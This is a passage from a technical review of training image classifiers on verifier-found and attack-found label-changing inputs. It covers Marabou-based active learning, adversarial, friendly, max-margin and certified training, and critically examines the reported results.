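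Spiegelman and colleagues propose their own selection method, FVAAL, which uses FGSM to estimate the distance to the boundary. It computes the gradient once per input, then runs a binary search between 0 and 1 for the smallest step that changes the prediction. This takes little computation, which matters because each round scores 10,000 candidates. The estimate can be badly wrong where the gradient is zero, as at the root (0.5, 0.5) of the two-input network. FGSM does not move the input there, so the binary search ends close to 1 and FVAAL would rank the input among the furthest from the boundary, although its ε* is 0.15.

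### From one label to ten more inputs

The verifier, Marabou, enters only after the person has labelled the batch. For each newly labelled root, the procedure is:

1. Find the network's predicted class at the root and the runner-up, the class with the second-highest score.
2. Ask Marabou for an input in the ball on which the runner-up scores more than the predicted class.
3. If Marabou returns one, exclude a small region around it and ask again, until there are ten.
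4. If Marabou finds nothing, enlarge the ball slightly and repeat the query.
5. Add all the found inputs to the training set with the root's label.

Each query may run for 30 minutes. Spiegelman and colleagues chose Marabou, but the method works with any verifier that returns concrete counterexamples.

This search differs from a search for the nearest label-changing input partly because it checks only the runner-up class. That replaces nine queries with one, but the runner-up's region need not be the closest. Suppose the margin over the runner-up is 1 and the absolute values of that margin's weights sum to 10, while the margin over a third class is 1.1 and the absolute values of its weights sum to 22. By the formula for a linear margin, the runner-up takes over at a distance of 0.1 and the third class at 0.05. Proving that no input in the ball changes the label to the runner-up therefore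 doesn't prove that the ball is free of label changes. The procedure doesn't need that second proof, since it responds by enlarging the ball.

The radius also depends on how the method chose the root. FVAAL and DFAL estimate the distance to the boundary, and the search uses that estimate plus 0.05. Marabou may return any input in the ball, so a root with an estimate of 0.01 can yield inputs 0.06 away. BADGE and random choice provide no estimate, so the search starts at a radius of 0.01, or about two and a half brightness levels. If Marabou finds nothing there and the ball grows in small steps, the first input it finds is at most one step farther from the root than the nearest input with the runner-up label, provided that every earlier query finished. This search therefore comes closer to finding a nearest input than the one that uses an estimate.

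Marabou searches for inputs that change the network's current prediction. When the network misclassifies a root and the correct class is the runner-up, Marabou therefore mostly finds inputs that the network already classifies correctly. This could happen often on CIFAR-10, where accuracy averaged less than 39% over the rounds.

### What the exclusions guarantee

Unless earlier results are excluded, a verifier could return the same counterexample ten times. Spiegelman and colleagues give the example of a found input whose first coordinate is 0.5, and require the next one to have a first coordinate below 0.4999 or above 0.5001. This rules out every input whose first coordinate is within that range, whatever its other coordinates, but allows an almost identical input just outside it, because 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one brightness level.

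This can achieve little, as the two-input network shows. At the root (0.6, 0.5), class B scores 0.2 against A's 0.3. The nearest label change is at x₁ = 0.65, so ε* is 0.05, and adding 0.05 gives a ball of radius 0.1. The label-changing inputs in this ball fill a rectangle, with x₁ between 0.65 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. If Marabou first returns (0.7, 0.6), the exclusion permits (0.69989, 0.6) next, and ten finds could all lie within about 0.001 of each other. FGSM with ten step sizes between 0.05 and 0.1 would return ten points along the line from (0.65, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.5). These would be further apart than the verifier's ten, although the verifier can reach the whole rectangle and FGSM only that line.

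A stricter exclusion would require the next input to differ from each earlier one by, say, 0.04 in at least one coordinate. For an MNIST image, the solver would then have to handle 1,568 alternatives for each earlier input, an increase or a decrease in any of 784 pixels. This rule still wouldn't ensure variety, because changing a single pixel by about ten brightness levels would satisfy it.

Smith (2020), in *Formal Verification of the Adversarial Robustness Property of Deep Neural Networks*, spreads out the found inputs by cutting the ball into smaller regions and searching them in parallel. In each region, his program first tries a randomised version of FGSM and runs the slower verifier only if that fails. Smith designed it to find as many label-changing inputs as possible for retraining. In the example, cutting the range of x₂ into five slices would give one input per slice, and the inputs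 from the first, third and fifth slices would differ by at least 0.04. An image has too many coordinates to cut them all, so Smith ranks them by their approximate influence on the network's output and cuts only the few most influential. The found inputs are therefore spread out only in those pixels.

### The experiment

Spiegelman and colleagues tested their method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The networks had one hidden layer, with 32 ReLUs for the first two datasets and 128 for CIFAR-10. Each run started from a random labelled set and added 50 labelled images in each of 20 rounds for the first two datasets, or 1,000 per round for CIFAR-10. Including the starting set, a run used at most 1,050 labels on each of the first two datasets and 21,000 on CIFAR-10. They repeated every experiment five times and averaged the results.

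A CIFAR-10 run could involve 200,000 successful queries, ten for each of the 20,000 chosen images. If each took the full 30 minutes, one run would last more than 11 years, so nearly all must have finished much sooner. Spiegelman and colleagues give no run times, so readers cannot compare the computing time with the labelling it saves.

The score for each run is the area under its accuracy-budget curve, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, which is roughly the average test accuracy over the rounds. For example, a run with accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 at equally spaced budgets scores 0.7. The table compares adding no inputs, up to ten from FGSM and up to ten from Marabou. With DFAL, one of the ten always comes from DeepFool, so at most nine differ between the FGSM and Marabou runs.

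| Images | Choice of examples | Nothing added | FGSM | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | BADGE | 0.825 | 0.871 | 0.874 |
| MNIST | DFAL | 0.836 | 0.872 | 0.868 |
| MNIST | random | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.841 |
| Fashion-MNIST | BADGE | 0.729 | 0.773 | 0.781 |
| Fashion-MNIST | DFAL | 0.716 | 0.768 | 0.763 |
| Fashion-MNIST | random | 0.720 | 0.758 | 0.764 |
| CIFAR-10 | BADGE | 0.372 | 0.364 | 0.382 |
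| CIFAR-10 | DFAL | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.377 |
| CIFAR-10 | random | 0.371 | 0.370 | 0.388 |

Adding inputs mattered more than choosing examples well. With nothing added, BADGE beat random choice by 0.009 on average over the three collections, while adding Marabou's inputs raised the average for random choice by 0.031. BADGE with Marabou's inputs had the highest average, 0.679, followed by FVAAL, which also uses Marabou's inputs, at 0.674.

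Some of this gain may come from longer training, especially where the network had seen few updates. Every variant trained for ten epochs per round in batches of 32, so a larger training set meant more weight updates. In the last MNIST round, 1,050 images give 330 updates, and up to 11,050 give about 3,460. Copying each labelled image ten times, or adding ten randomly perturbed copies, would have separated this effect from the value of the found inputs. On CIFAR-10, where the training sets were much larger, Marabou's inputs raised the area by only 0.010 to 0.017, compared with 0.032 to 0.052 on the grey images.

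In the DFAL results, about three quarters of the gain came from the first added input, which the gradient attack DeepFool found. DFAL averaged 0.639 with nothing added, 0.662 with the DeepFool input, and 0.669 with nine more inputs from Marabou. On CIFAR-10, the nine extra inputs added only 0.0001.

### Marabou's inputs against FGSM's

Marabou's inputs did better than FGSM's in six of the nine pairings. Averaged over the three collections, the areas for Marabou and FGSM were 0.679 and 0.669 with BADGE, 0.669 and 0.669 with DFAL, and 0.664 and 0.660 with random choice. If the two sources were equally good and the pairings independent, Marabou's inputs would still do better in at least six of the nine about a quarter of the time. Spiegelman and colleagues don't report how much the five repeats differed, so a gap of 0.003 or 0.004 could easily be chance. They claim in the abstract that the verifier's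 inputs contribute "substantially more" than those of gradient attacks, which is too strong for these figures.

The case for Marabou depends on CIFAR-10, where it beat FGSM in all three pairings by 0.010 to 0.018. On the grey images it won three of six, and the average difference was almost zero. The CIFAR-10 result may also be explained by the radii. FGSM used steps between 0.05 and 0.1, or 13 to 26 brightness levels. Marabou started at 0.01, five to ten times less, for BADGE and random choice, the two pairings with the largest gaps. Adding FGSM's inputs left the area unchanged or slightly lower, so its steps may have been too large for colour photographs. Running FGSM at Marabou's radii would show whether the gains came from the verifier or from the smaller changes.

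FGSM is also the weakest of the common attacks. PGD can start from a different random point each time, so it can return ten different inputs for one root. It would generate 200,000 inputs in under seven minutes at the speed measured in *E-Globe*, though that comparison used different networks. Without a PGD baseline, the experiment can't show that a verifier is worth its computing time, even if Marabou's advantage over FGSM is real.

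Spiegelman and colleagues measured accuracy only on unaltered test images. Training on label-changing inputs might also move the decision boundary away from the examples, and the ten inputs might help more with this than with accuracy on unaltered images. Searching for ε* on test images before and after training would have tested this, and would probably have been feasible on networks with 32 ReLUs.

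### Does variety explain the difference?

Spiegelman and colleagues suspect that Marabou's inputs work better because they are more varied. To measure variety, they took 50 roots from the last round, passed the inputs found around them through the network, and computed the distance between the hidden-layer outputs of every two inputs. The average distance was larger for Marabou's inputs in all nine pairings, by 17% to 48%. On MNIST with random choice, for example, it was 36.6 against 26.5.

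This average is a poor measure of variety around a single root. With ten inputs for each of 50 roots, only 2,250 of the 124,750 pairs, under 2%, share a root. The rest compare inputs that started from different images, which would be far apart even if the search found nearly identical inputs around each root. Each variant also used its own trained network to compute the features, so a network with larger hidden values would appear to have more varied inputs. Averaging only over pairs that share a root, in one fixed network, would avoid both problems.

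More variety did not reliably mean higher accuracy on MNIST either. Marabou's inputs were more spread out than FGSM's in all three pairings but did worse in two. Random choice had both the largest relative increase in spread, 38%, and the largest loss in area, 0.011.

### Who was first

Spiegelman and colleagues don't cite IADA, which Liu and Liu had already described as a possible form of active learning. IADA is closest to membership query synthesis, in which the learner constructs an input and has it labelled.

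Spiegelman and colleagues' claim to be the first to use verifier-generated inputs in active learning is therefore too broad as worded. Their combination of choosing a real example from a pool, requesting its label and copying that label to several verifier-found inputs does appear to be new. The difference matters when the number of labels is fixed, because each label requested in IADA covers one constructed input near the boundary, while each label requested in their method covers a real example and up to ten nearby inputs assumed to share its label. No experiment has compared the two methods using the same number of requested labels.

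### Conv-Reluplex: searching around features

Outside active learning, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) also generated many inputs with a verifier and trained on them in *Conv-Reluplex*. The newest publication they cite is from 2018, so the work is probably several years older than its date suggests. They wanted to use Reluplex on convolutional networks, which compute local features of an image and then classify those features with ordinary layers. Reluplex could handle only the ordinary layers.

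They therefore search around an image's features instead of its pixels. The network computes the features of a correctly classified image, and pooling keeps the largest value in each small window. Reluplex searches a ball of radius δ around the pooled features for a point that the remaining layers assign to another class. To turn such a point back into an image, the program has to undo the pooling and the convolution.

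To reverse the max-pooling, the program lowers every value in a window that exceeds the new maximum. If the window held 1, 1, 5 and 6 and the new maximum is 4, it becomes 1, 1, 4 and 4. The rule as printed fails when the new maximum is higher than the old one. If the new maximum is 7, no value exceeds it, so the window stays the same and its maximum is still 6. The rebuilt image can then differ from the counterexample that Reluplex found, and only running the network on the image shows whether the prediction changes.

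For the convolution, the program uses linear programming to find pixel values between 0 and 1 that produce the required features. If there is no solution, it discards the counterexample. There are usually many solutions, and it can pick the one with the largest or smallest total brightness. The constraints don't involve the original image, so the result may be far from it in L-infinity distance. In Xu and colleagues' worked example, with 15 pixels and 3 features, two pixels appear in no equation and can take any value. They observe that one rebuilt image of a 6 is very noisy, although a person can still read the digit.

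A radius in feature space does not correspond to a fixed distance in pixels. Doubling every weight and bias in the convolution and halving the weights that follow it would double the features without changing the predictions, so the same δ would cover half as large a relative change. A proof still covers some pixel changes, which can be worked out from the convolution's weights. The filter in the worked example adds five pixels, so changing every pixel by up to 0.12 moves a feature by at most 0.6, and a proof at δ = 0.6 covers all such changes. A counterexample, however, does not limit how far the rebuilt image can be from the original.

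For the training experiment, Xu and colleagues generated 200 images each for the digits 1, 3 and 6, using half for training and half for testing. They trained the existing network for ten more epochs on the 300 training images and 9,700 ordinary ones. Its accuracy on the held-out generated images rose from 0% to 99.65%, while its accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 94.98% to 94.89%.

The rise from 0% is less impressive than it looks because the search had selected images that fooled the old network, so that network got every held-out image wrong. Retraining changes the boundary, so those images no longer mark the new network's weak points. The held-out images may also closely resemble the training images. Xu and colleagues describe producing many counterexamples instead of one, but they don't state how many original images the 200 per digit came from. The test shows that the network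 learned to classify this kind of noisy image, but not whether a new search would find other counterexamples as easily.

They did run a new search at δ = 0.6 on one image each of a 1, a 3 and a 6. Before retraining, the network could mistake the 1 for five other digits, and the 3 and the 6 for two each. After retraining, Reluplex proved that no other class was reachable for the 3 and the 6, but the 1 could still become a 7 or a 9. This is better evidence than the 99.65%, though it covers only three images. Retraining may also have changed the scale of the features, so a radius of 0.6 might not represent the same amount of change before and after.

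## Training on nearest inputs compared with worst-case inputs and certified bounds

IADA and the active-learning method of Spiegelman and colleagues add inputs to the training set. Most research on making networks resist small input changes instead alters the loss at every weight update. Adversarial training searches the ball around each example for the input with the highest loss and trains on it. Certified training minimises a proven upper bound on the loss over the whole ball.

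### Three losses for one root

Write L(θ; x, y) for the loss of a network with weights θ on an input x with label y. For a root x₀ with label y₀ and its ball of radius ε, the three methods use these losses:

Nearest input: L(θ; x\*, y₀), where x\* is the label-changing input in the ball nearest to x₀ (0 if the ball contains none)

Worst case: the maximum of L(θ; x, y₀) over all x in the ball

Certified: ln(1 + Σ e^(−bⱼ)), summed over the rival classes j, where bⱼ is a proven lower bound on the margin over class j throughout the ball

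The certified loss is the usual cross-entropy loss with each margin replaced by its bound. Since x\* lies in the ball, its loss is at most the worst-case loss, which is at most the certified loss.

Computing the exact worst case at every update would take far too long, so adversarial training approximates it with PGD. From a starting point in the ball, PGD repeats

x ← project(x + α · sign(gradient of L with respect to x))

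for K steps of size α, where "project" pulls the input back into the ball. The loss at the final point is a lower limit on the worst case. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, describe the two established methods in these terms, as minimising a lower and an upper limit on the same quantity.

The two-input network from the earlier sections shows how the losses differ. Its root (0.5, 0.5) has margin 0.3 − h₁ − h₂ and ε\* = 0.15. In this example, training can change only the weights on h₁ and h₂, which are both 1. At radius 0.2, we use (0.65, 0.5) as the nearest label-changing input and (0.7, 0.5) as the input that PGD finds. For the certified loss, interval arithmetic gives a margin of at least 0.3 − 4ε. The gradient columns show how strongly each loss pushes each weight down.

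| Training on | Margin, ε = 0.2 | Loss | Gradient | Margin, ε = 0.1 | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the root only | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0 |
| the nearest input | 0 | 0.693 | 0.075 | none found | 0 | 0 |
| the worst case (PGD) | −0.1 | 0.744 | 0.105 | 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.048 |
| the certified bound | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.249 | −0.1 | 0.744 | 0.105 |

Ordinary training leaves both weights unchanged because h₁ and h₂ are 0 at the root. The certified loss changes them the most because its interval bound is loose.

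### What each loss contributes to a weight update

With two classes, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)) for margin m, and its slope with respect to the margin is −p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the wrong class. An update therefore pushes up the margin at the chosen input in proportion to p.

When two labels tie, the correct label's probability p is ½ and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. With more than two classes, the loss is still about 0.69 if the other classes score much lower, and higher if they don't. If all ten MNIST classes tied, it would be ln 10, about 2.30. Training on the nearest label-changing input gives about the same loss for every training example that has one, however far away that input is.

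A worst-case input can lie deep in the wrong class. At a margin of −5, the loss is 5.01, more than seven times its value at a tie, but the size of its gradient with respect to the margin, p, only about doubles, from 0.5 to 0.993. The average loss therefore exaggerates the difference between the methods, although a few inputs deep in the wrong class can still dominate a batch.

When two classes tie, the loss is the same whichever one is the label, but the label determines the direction of the update. Adversarial and certified training always push the decision boundary away from the training example, whereas an expert's label can pull it closer.

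Nearest-input training adds nothing for a root with no label change in its ball, as the table shows for radius 0.1. PGD still finds the input where the margin is smallest, and training on it widens the margin further. The certified loss also keeps pushing the margin wider, here harder than at a tie, because its bound is negative even though the real margin is not. The push from nearest-input training stops abruptly. If ε\* rises from 0.199 to 0.201 in a search with ε = 0.2, the push drops from half strength to nothing, although the network is hardly safer. Under adversarial training, the push fades gradually as the margin grows.

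### Friendly adversarial training

In adversarial training, a high-loss input may fall among real examples of another class while keeping the label of the example it was made from. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, call this the cross-over mixture problem and blame it for the loss of clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered inputs. They trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the output of one of its last layers. The two classes overlapped heavily with PGD inputs but stayed mostly apart with milder ones.

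Their method, friendly adversarial training, chooses the milder inputs as follows:

minimise L(θ; x, y₀) over x in the ball

subject to L(θ; x, y₀) − min over classes y of L(θ; x, y) ≥ ρ

For cross-entropy, the difference between two classes' losses equals the difference between their scores, so the condition requires the wrong class's score to lead by at least ρ. Among the inputs that meet this condition, the method picks the one with the lowest loss. Liu and Liu adopted the idea for IADA. In their general formulation they look for "the most friendly adversarial data", and they then measure friendliness by L-infinity distance instead of loss.

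The two measures can lead to different inputs. On the two-input network with ε = 0.2 and ρ close to 0, the point (0.6, 0.7) is as friendly as any other because the classes tie there. Its distance from the root is 0.2, while ε\* is 0.15.

In practice, Zhang and colleagues run PGD and stop it τ steps after the prediction changes. Starting at (0.52, 0.5) with steps of 0.05, PGD on the example network reaches x₁ = 0.57, 0.62 and then 0.67, where the label has changed. With τ = 0 it stops there, at distance 0.17 from the root, instead of going on to 0.7. If the prediction never changes, PGD runs all its steps and training still uses the result.

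Stopping early also saves computation, especially at the start of training, when one or two steps are often enough. Zhang and colleagues found that the average number of steps rose as the network became more robust.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 with Wide ResNets, a family of large image networks. The last column gives accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that adds a robustness term to the ordinary loss.

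| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-32-10 | standard adversarial | 87.30% | 45.80% |
| WRN-32-10 | friendly, radius 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% |
| WRN-32-10 | friendly, radius 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% |
| WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% |
| WRN-34-10 | friendly TRADES, radius 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% |

Friendly training at 8/255 gained two points of clean accuracy and kept its resistance to PGD. The 0.33-point difference in accuracy under attack is smaller than the spread of 0.41 reported for that accuracy. The results for standard training and TRADES come from other papers, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gains.

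In Zhang and colleagues' tests, clean accuracy fell steadily as τ grew, while accuracy under attack rose at first and levelled off at around two extra steps. Gaining robustness therefore did reduce clean accuracy somewhat, although they conclude that it need not. The experiment supports the narrower claim that pushing inputs far past the boundary lowers clean accuracy and adds little robustness.

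### Maximising the distance to the boundary

A fixed radius works badly for some roots. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) proposes max-margin adversarial training (MMA), which increases each root's own minimum distortion, ε\*, called its margin. For each correctly classified root, MMA minimises the cross-entropy loss at the nearest label-changing input until ε\* reaches a chosen maximum, d_max. For a misclassified root, it minimises the ordinary loss at the root itself.

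A theorem justifies training on the nearest label-changing input. If the loss and the distance are smooth and that input is unique, the gradient of ε\*, the distance to it, with respect to the weights is a multiple of the gradient of the loss there. An update that lowers the loss at that input therefore raises ε\*. For ReLU networks, which aren't smooth, Ding and colleagues prove a weaker version that still requires a unique nearest input.

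They also explain that if the fixed radius ε is smaller than a root's ε\*, lowering the worst-case loss raises a lower limit on ε\*. If ε is larger, it raises only an upper limit, and ε\* may shrink. In an experiment with Euclidean distance on CIFAR-10, they used a strong attack to estimate how far 500 training examples were from the boundary. After standard adversarial training, 37.8% of the examples were within 0.05 of the boundary, compared with 20.4% after MMA. Standard adversarial training had also moved the boundary farther from some easy examples than the training radius required.

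The next table shows their L-infinity results on CIFAR-10. The number after each method's name is ε or d_max in units of 1/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attacks at 8/255 | Attacks at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-8 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| PGD-16 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
| PGD-24 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% |
| MMA-12 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 11.45% |
| MMA-32 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% |
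| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% |

PGD training at 24/255 collapsed to roughly the accuracy of guessing among ten classes. MMA kept its clean accuracy with d_max at 32/255, apparently because it trains on perturbations only slightly larger than those the model already resists at each training example. This makes MMA less sensitive to a badly chosen radius. At 8/255, however, its robust accuracy was less than one point higher than that of PGD-8 and nearly six points lower than that of TRADES. All the robust accuracies were measured with attacks, so the true ones may be lower.

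MMA uses PGD instead of a verifier. It runs PGD at some starting radius, then searches along the line from the root to the result for the point where the prediction changes. The label-changing input it finds is near the boundary but may not be the nearest one. Ding and colleagues found that training only on such inputs flattened the loss around each example, which made PGD worse at finding the next ones, so they added the ordinary loss on unaltered examples. A complete verifier doesn't depend on the slope of the loss, so exact search might help most when the loss is flat, but nobody appears to have tried it with MMA.

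### One point in a moving ball

Training on a single nearest input may leave the network's output unchanged elsewhere in the ball. On the two-input network, every input on the edge from (0.65, 0.35) to (0.65, 0.65) is equally near the training example. An update with step size 1 at (0.65, 0.5) lowers both weights to 0.925 and raises ε\* from 0.15 to 0.162. The same update at (0.65, 0.65), where h₂ is 0, lowers only the weight on h₁, to 0.85. The label still changes at (0.65, 0.35), so ε\* remains 0.15.

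This doesn't contradict the theorem behind MMA, because the nearest input here isn't unique. But the verifier's arbitrary choice among equally near inputs can determine whether an update helps. The next search would return (0.65, 0.35), and training on that would raise ε\* to 0.176. Two searches were necessary because the nearest input moved by 0.3 after one update.

A worst-case input has the same weakness. PGD might end at (0.7, 0.7), and training on that point also leaves ε\* at 0.15. The certified bound covers the whole ball, and one update on it raises ε\* to just under 0.2. The update does this by guarding against combinations of h₁ and h₂ that never occur. On a real task, this uses up capacity the network needs to classify its inputs.

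The nearest label-changing input changes as the network trains, so a training method needs a fast search. Training with K steps of PGD takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, according to *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), so seven steps take about eight times as much. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that seven-step training reached 45% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in 17.49 minutes using techniques from fast ordinary training, compared with 4,966 minutes for the original procedure. A verifier would need days or more to search once around every example. On small networks, the best of several attacks came within 2% to 4% of the exact minimum distance on average.

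The case for an exact search is therefore strongest when a training method searches rarely and keeps the results, as IADA does. If the search is repeated at every update, both PGD's approximate answer and the exact one are soon out of date.

### Adversarial and certified training in 2026

Certified training mostly uses interval bound propagation (IBP), which applies interval arithmetic at each training step. Training with tighter linear bounds usually produces worse networks. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations from earlier work. First, the tighter bounds make the loss jump as the weights change, which hinders optimisation. Second, training with intervals leads to weights for which interval bounds are fairly tight.

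Training on interval bounds (IBP) alone greatly reduces clean accuracy, so recent methods combine the bounds with adversarial attacks. For example, MTL-IBP minimises α times the IBP loss plus (1 − α) times the loss at a PGD input. SABR finds a PGD input, then computes intervals only over a smaller box around it. The resulting losses are not guaranteed upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a verifier has to check the trained network.

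AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, replaces the PGD part with a comparison to a teacher, which is an adversarially trained copy of the network. Training pushes the network to give the perturbed input the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered root. These soft labels limit the margin that training aims for. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the target margin is ln 9, or about 2.2, whereas training on an ordinary label always favours a larger margin. The soft label is still copied from the root, so it is not a new judgement about the perturbed input.

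The table compares adversarial training, pure IBP and AD-CERT on the same seven-layer architecture. "Attacked" is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, and "proven" is the share for which a verifier proved that no input in the ball changes the label.

| Images and radius | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: attacked | IBP: clean | IBP: proven | AD-CERT: clean | AD-CERT: proven |
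|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 98.97% | 98.87% | 98.26% | 99.25% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | 98.54% | 93.80% | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | 67.49% | 55.99% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% | 53.69% | 35.84% |

On MNIST, training a network for certified robustness lowers its clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the ReLU network with the highest certified accuracy misclassifies almost half of the unaltered images. SortNet, which sorts values instead of using ReLUs, does better at this radius, with 40.39% certified accuracy and 54.84% clean accuracy.

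Melis and colleagues report the proven accuracy of the adversarially trained networks as roughly zero because α,β-CROWN verified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are a small sample, and a network with 26% provable images would fail on all ten about one time in twenty. But none of the ten were verified in any setting they tried, so the true shares of provable images are probably low.

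Recent gains in certified training are smaller than they look. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, automatically retuned several methods and compared them across the full range of trade-offs between clean and proven accuracy. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, retuning SABR improved both measures by more than one point, which is more than AD-CERT's 0.48-point lead in proven accuracy over the best earlier ReLU method. At 8/255 they found that progress had stalled, and that pure IBP was still among the best methods when clean accuracy mattered more. They also note that researchers commonly tune on the test set. Every method did worse when Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images instead.

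Adversarial training does better with larger networks and more data. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues reached 60.07% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under strong attacks at 8/255, without images from outside the training set. This was a record at the time, though later methods may well have passed it. They had to counter robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack keeps rising on training images but falls on test images. They prevented most of it by replacing patches of each image with patches from another and averaging the weights over training steps. Adding 500,000 images with machine-assigned labels removed it completely. Adversarial training evidently needs more varied examples as well as harder versions of existing ones.

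None of these results shows what happens when training data are scarce, which is the problem IADA addresses. For someone who wants better accuracy on unaltered inputs, the CIFAR-10 figures are a reason not to use either established method at a large radius.

### Attacks and verifiers in one program

Melis and colleagues use attacks during training and a verifier afterwards. *Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) combines the two within each query. It runs FGSM and an iterative version of it, and calls the verifier, which uses α,β-CROWN bounds, only if the attacks fail. On 512 MNIST images at radius 0.1, this cut the average time from 1.21 to 0.22 seconds per image.

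The attacks settled 40% of the images. If those images had been typical, skipping their proofs would have saved well under half of the time. The reported speedup implies that the verifier took much longer on them, about 2.7 seconds each compared with 0.23 for the rest. This is plausible because a verifier trying to prove a false statement keeps improving its bounds until it gives up.

Deshmukh and colleagues also compared training methods by the share of test images with a proof:

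| Images and radius | Ordinary | IBP | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.01 | 3% | 18% | 30% |
| MNIST, 0.04 | 0% | 47% | 43% |
| MNIST, 0.08 | 0% | 78% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.002 | 55% | 51% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.008 | 0% | 0% | 58% |

They conclude that certified training is better on simple images and adversarial training on complex ones. Their data don't support this. On MNIST, the proven share rises with the radius for both IBP and PGD. For a single network tested on similar images, that share can only fall or stay the same as the radius grows, and randomly sampling 512 images can't explain a rise from 18% to 78%. Either the networks differed between radii or the measurements contain an error.

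The CIFAR-10 comparison has a different problem: PGD was trained at a radius of 8/255 and IBP at only 2/255, which gave PGD an advantage in the test. Pure IBP also reached 55.99% at 2/255 (about 0.008) in the table from Melis and colleagues, while Deshmukh and colleagues report 0% at that radius. Their recursive network design may explain part of the gap, but their result is weak evidence about IBP in general. The speedup from running attacks first is a more dependable finding. Deshmukh and colleagues do not add the label-changing inputs they find to the training data.

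### Exact inputs against attack-found ones

No published study appears to compare otherwise identical networks, one trained on exact nearest inputs and the other on inputs found by attacks, with the same radius and labels. Spiegelman and colleagues compared Marabou with FGSM and copied labels in both cases, but the radii differed and Marabou's inputs weren't the nearest ones. IADA's comparison with COAP changed both the labels and the training signal.

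The closest evidence comes from *Fast is better than free*, which trained small MNIST networks at radius 0.3, some on inputs from one-step FGSM and others on inputs from 40-step PGD, and then computed their exact robustness with a mixed-integer solver. The FGSM-trained networks were nearly as robust as the PGD-trained ones, even though FGSM is a much weaker search. *Adversarial Training for Free!* had reported that networks trained on FGSM inputs resist one-step attacks but fail against PGD, so the details of the training evidently matter. Both papers trained on inputs chosen to raise the loss, rather than on the nearest label-changing inputs.

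Training on nearest inputs found by a verifier may or may not work better than training on those found by an attack. On the two-input network, whether ε\* changed depended only on which of the equally near points was chosen, and a verifier that picks one arbitrarily has no advantage over an attack there.
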